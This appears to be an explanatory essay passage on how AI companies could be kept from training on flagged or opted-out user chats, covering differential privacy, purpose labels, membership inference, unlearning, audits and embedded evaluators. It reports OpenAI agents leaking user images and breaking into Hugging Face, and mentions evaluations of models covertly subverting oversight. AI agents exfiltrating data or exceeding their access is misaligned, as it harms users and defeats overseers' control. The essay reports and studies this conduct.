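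Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee instead. Let *D* be a collection of chats and *D′* the same collection without one user's chats. A method *M* that turns chats into a report is ε-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible reports,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*],

and the same holds with *D* and *D′* swapped. If ε is 0.1, including a user's chats can raise the probability of any report by at most about 11%. The method achieves this by adding random noise, and the guarantee holds however much an attacker already knows.

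*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a Clio-like system. It clusters the chats with added noise and selects keywords for each cluster in a differentially private way, and a language model then writes the summary from the keywords. The noise hides anything rare, which is a drawback for safety. If only one person has tried a new kind of attack, a differentially private report can't reliably reveal it, so safety staff still need access to individual chats.

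Both kinds of tool reduce the number of employees with a good reason to open the original chats. They don't stop a company from training on those chats, though, because the company still has them.

### Labels that follow the data

A company can enforce the ban automatically before data enters training. Each record carries a label listing its permitted purposes, and each training run has a declared purpose. Software compares the two before loading the record. *How Meta enforces purpose limitation via Privacy Aware Infrastructure at scale* (2024) describes a system of this general kind that Meta uses for user data.

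Suppose the programmer has opted out of training and the company follows a safety-training rule. The session's label then permits its use for enforcement and safety training. If an engineer includes the session in a run declared as capability training, the software rejects the session and records the attempt. The software accepts the session if the run trains a misuse classifier.

A ban is harder to enforce on material derived from the session. An engineer could ask a language model to write a new programming exercise based on the bug, with different names and code. The exercise would teach the next model the same repair, but a privacy filter would find nothing to remove from it, and a search for the programmer's words would find no match.

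One solution is for derived data to inherit only the purposes that all its sources permit. If *P*(*x*) is the set of purposes permitted for *x*, then an exercise based on a session and a textbook has

*P*(exercise) = *P*(session) ∩ *P*(textbook).

Even if the textbook permits everything, the exercise permits only enforcement and safety training. The software can apply this rule only if it keeps a record of data lineage, meaning which sources went into each new item. For the programmer's session, sensible labels might be:

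| Derived item | Permitted use |
|---|---|
| Reviewer's label of "attempted break-in" | Enforcement and safety training |
| Fifty synthetic variations of the attack | Safety training |
| Programming exercise based on the bug | Safety training only, so it can't go into a coding run |
| Summary of the session | The same as the session |
| Monthly count of attempted break-ins | Any use |
| Classifier trained on the session | Detecting misuse, but not scoring answers for capability training |

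Label inheritance needs exceptions. If everything influenced by a flagged chat kept the chat's label forever, the company would soon be unable to use its own statistics, such as the monthly count. A reasonable test is whether the item would have been almost the same without the chat, which is true of the count but not of the exercise. Differential privacy is a precise version of this test, but staff would have to judge most cases themselves, and they would be under pressure to approve useful data.

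Labels also fail if an engineer declares a false purpose or pastes the text into a new file. They have to cover models as well as data. Otherwise, the company could train a safety research model on flagged chats and then train its next general model on the research model's answers.

### The images that leaked from OpenAI's training systems

Labels can't protect data from a system that has permission to use it. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites, at unlisted links. According to *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026), the agents had sent out data from OpenAI's internal training and testing systems. The images came from users who had not opted out of training, so the leak involved data held for training rather than abuse monitoring logs. Nothing in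 the accounts suggests that anyone had flagged the images.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* that OpenAI removes account details before training, then uses a version of its Privacy Filter to strip out names, contact details and account numbers. But some identifying information may remain, according to people familiar with the company's practices cited in *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026). OpenAI declined to say whether the leaked images showed real people.

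OpenAI also said it could not link the images back to user accounts. That keeps a curious employee from identifying users, but it presumably means the company can't tell the affected users about the leak.

The leak is a good argument for keeping training pools small, even though it involved only 53 images from a service with over a billion users and there is no public evidence that anyone was harmed. A purpose label would not have prevented it, because OpenAI was allowed to train on the images. Opting out did protect people, because it kept their images out of the pool. A company that copied flagged chats into a similar pool would expose some of its most sensitive records to the same risk, even if it trained on them only for safety. It would need to restrict what its agents can send to the internet as well as what they can read.

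OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, an AI company. It said the leaks happened before it added safeguards in response to that break-in. By late September, it had worked with the hosting sites to remove most but not all of the images.

### Whether a finished model reveals its training data

If an outsider suspects that a company trained a model on a particular chat, they can try to check with a method called membership inference. Models usually predict text from their training data slightly better than other text, so the tester measures how well the model predicts the chat and compares the result with those of models that weren't trained on it.

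Tests for whether any single text was used to train a model are unreliable. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues ran one of the strongest in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), using models of up to a billion parameters. In practical settings its AUC, the chance that it scores a random training text higher than a random unused one, stayed below 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers could also train many comparison models, which a ChatGPT user can't do.

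Suppose a test has an AUC of 0.6 and its scores for used and unused chats follow bell curves of equal width. If the tester sets the threshold so that the test wrongly flags only 1% of unused chats, it will catch about 2.5% of the used ones, so no court should rely on it to decide whether a single chat was used.

Testing many chats together works much better. Under the same assumptions, comparing the average scores of about 120 used and 120 unused chats would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But the two groups have to be alike in every other way. If the suspected chats are older, for example, the model may predict them better because more of its other training data covers the events they mention.

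Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, and suggest planting random text as one way around it. An auditor could write 1,000 similar passages, choose one at random, and send it from an opted-out account in a chat designed to trigger a flag. If the company never trained on the chat, the chosen passage has a one in 1,000 chance of being the one the model predicts best, so a top rank would be good evidence of training.

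A lower rank would prove much less, because a model can learn from a passage without memorising it, and the company may filter out odd text. The auditor also needs the model's exact probabilities, which companies often don't provide. A positive result would show that the model was trained on the chat, but not whether engineers had used it to teach coding or refusals.

Detection is even harder if a company trains its model with strict differential privacy, because the model would then reveal almost nothing about any one chat, including whether the company had trained on it.

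### Why removing learned data is hard

If a company discovers a forbidden chat in its training data, it can delete the chat, but what the model learned from the chat isn't stored separately. Training on each example slightly adjusts billions of numbers in the model, and later examples adjust the same numbers again. The only certain remedy is expensive retraining without the chat, which model deletion orders can require.

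Engineers can make data easier to remove after training by dividing it into groups and training a separate model on each. With twenty equal groups, removing one chat means retraining one model on a twentieth of the data. This works for some classifiers, but a leading chatbot gets much of its ability from training one large model on all the data.

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the effect of chosen data from a model without retraining it, but its success is often superficial. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested models after applying unlearning methods designed to remove certain texts while preserving the models' other abilities. The models retained 21% of the targeted knowledge on average. After the researchers compressed the models by storing their weights less precisely, a common way to save memory, the figure rose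 to 83%.

Capability training on a flagged chat would be even harder to undo. A tester can check whether a model still knows a fact, but the programmer's sixty messages would mostly improve a general skill that the model also learned from thousands of other sources, so no one could tell which part to remove.

Companies can more easily stop a model from repeating something than remove what it learned. OpenAI's *Privacy Designed With Intelligence* says people can ask the company to remove verifiable personal data "from model outputs". This can protect someone's privacy, but the company keeps whatever the model learned from the data.

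### Audits and regulators

A good audit would start with the company's records, because it is hard to tell from a finished model what data it was trained on. The auditor could choose 1,000 flagged chats at random from users who had opted out, then search for each one in the data used for a particular training run. If none appeared, the auditor could be 95% confident that the company had used fewer than 0.3% of such chats in that run. If the company also kept records of the sources of its training data, the auditor could search for exercises and summaries derived from the chats.

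Checking a ban on reuse depends on the company handing over a complete list of its training data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check that list. The developer saves copies of the model during training and gives them to a verifier, along with the training data. The verifier then reruns some stretches of training to see whether each copy leads to the next. A developer that had hidden data would risk a mismatch. Rerunning even part of a large training run is expensive, however, and the company would have to show an outsider some of its most valuable secrets.

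Published documents can't replace this kind of access. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* found it unclear which products supplied the opted-in user data used to train Claude 4. Someone who can't tell which product the chats came from is unlikely to find out whether any of them were flagged.

Under Article 58 of the GDPR, European data protection authorities can audit a company, enter its premises, order it to provide information, access the personal data it processes, and ban the processing. In Canada, regulators investigated OpenAI, including its use of ChatGPT conversations to develop models, according to a report published by OIPC BC, British Columbia's privacy regulator. The vast majority of OpenAI's training data came from the public internet, so conversations were a small part of what they had to examine.

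A regulator usually needs a reason to investigate. Employees may be the most likely to provide one, because they know what went into a training run. The public learned about Project Lily from leaked documents.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, both companies let outside evaluators work inside them. These evaluators are better placed than almost anyone else to notice forbidden training, but their main task is to find out whether the models are dangerous.

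METR has the broadest access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require them to remove information in certain categories, including customer data.

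Embedded evaluators could also check promises about training data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September that such evaluators would verify "adherence to safety practices and commitments" and help assess "training pipelines and processes" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). A promise not to train on enterprise data could reasonably count as one of these commitments, but neither the pledge nor Anthropic's announcement specifically mentions checking how the company uses customers' chats.

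OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI announced work with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), their access can include training and evaluation data, depending on what each assessment needs.

| Evaluator | Main task | Access relevant to training data |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Internal tools, but no stated task of tracing users' chats |
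| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers | Relevant training data and records of changes to training |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The model's attempts at tasks during that run, and monitoring records |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Many transcripts from earlier training and test runs |
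| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study models' internal workings and help debug training | No specific training data named |

Several evaluators' remits cover training data, but none of the published descriptions mentions checking whether that data came from flagged chats or opted-out users. Apollo Research, for example, will examine whether training rewards models for subverting oversight. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, which might be long enough to trace the source of a sample of records if OpenAI agreed to add that task.

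The terms would also limit what an evaluator could do with an accidental discovery. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which OpenAI decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, though the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee will receive the full findings. Transluce says this isn't comparable to "employee-level" access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

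Under Apollo's agreement, its evaluators can't publish what OpenAI employees tell them unless they confirm it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The same arrangement would suit a data audit, where an evaluator could ask a company to attest that no flagged chats from opted-out users had entered a particular training run. A false attestation would be much harder to explain as a misunderstanding of the privacy policy.

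Redactions are a problem even with broader access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers, though METR could still publish its main conclusions. An audit of training data would probably be redacted too, because lists of data sources are valuable to competitors and the chats are private, so readers would have to trust the auditor's judgement.

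Gyges objects that METR has close social ties to AI companies, too few staff, and only authority that Anthropic can revoke. The last objection is the most serious for a ban on reuse, because a company could cut off an evaluator who started asking about its training data. The FTC's order against Twitter avoided this problem by requiring independent assessments for 20 years.
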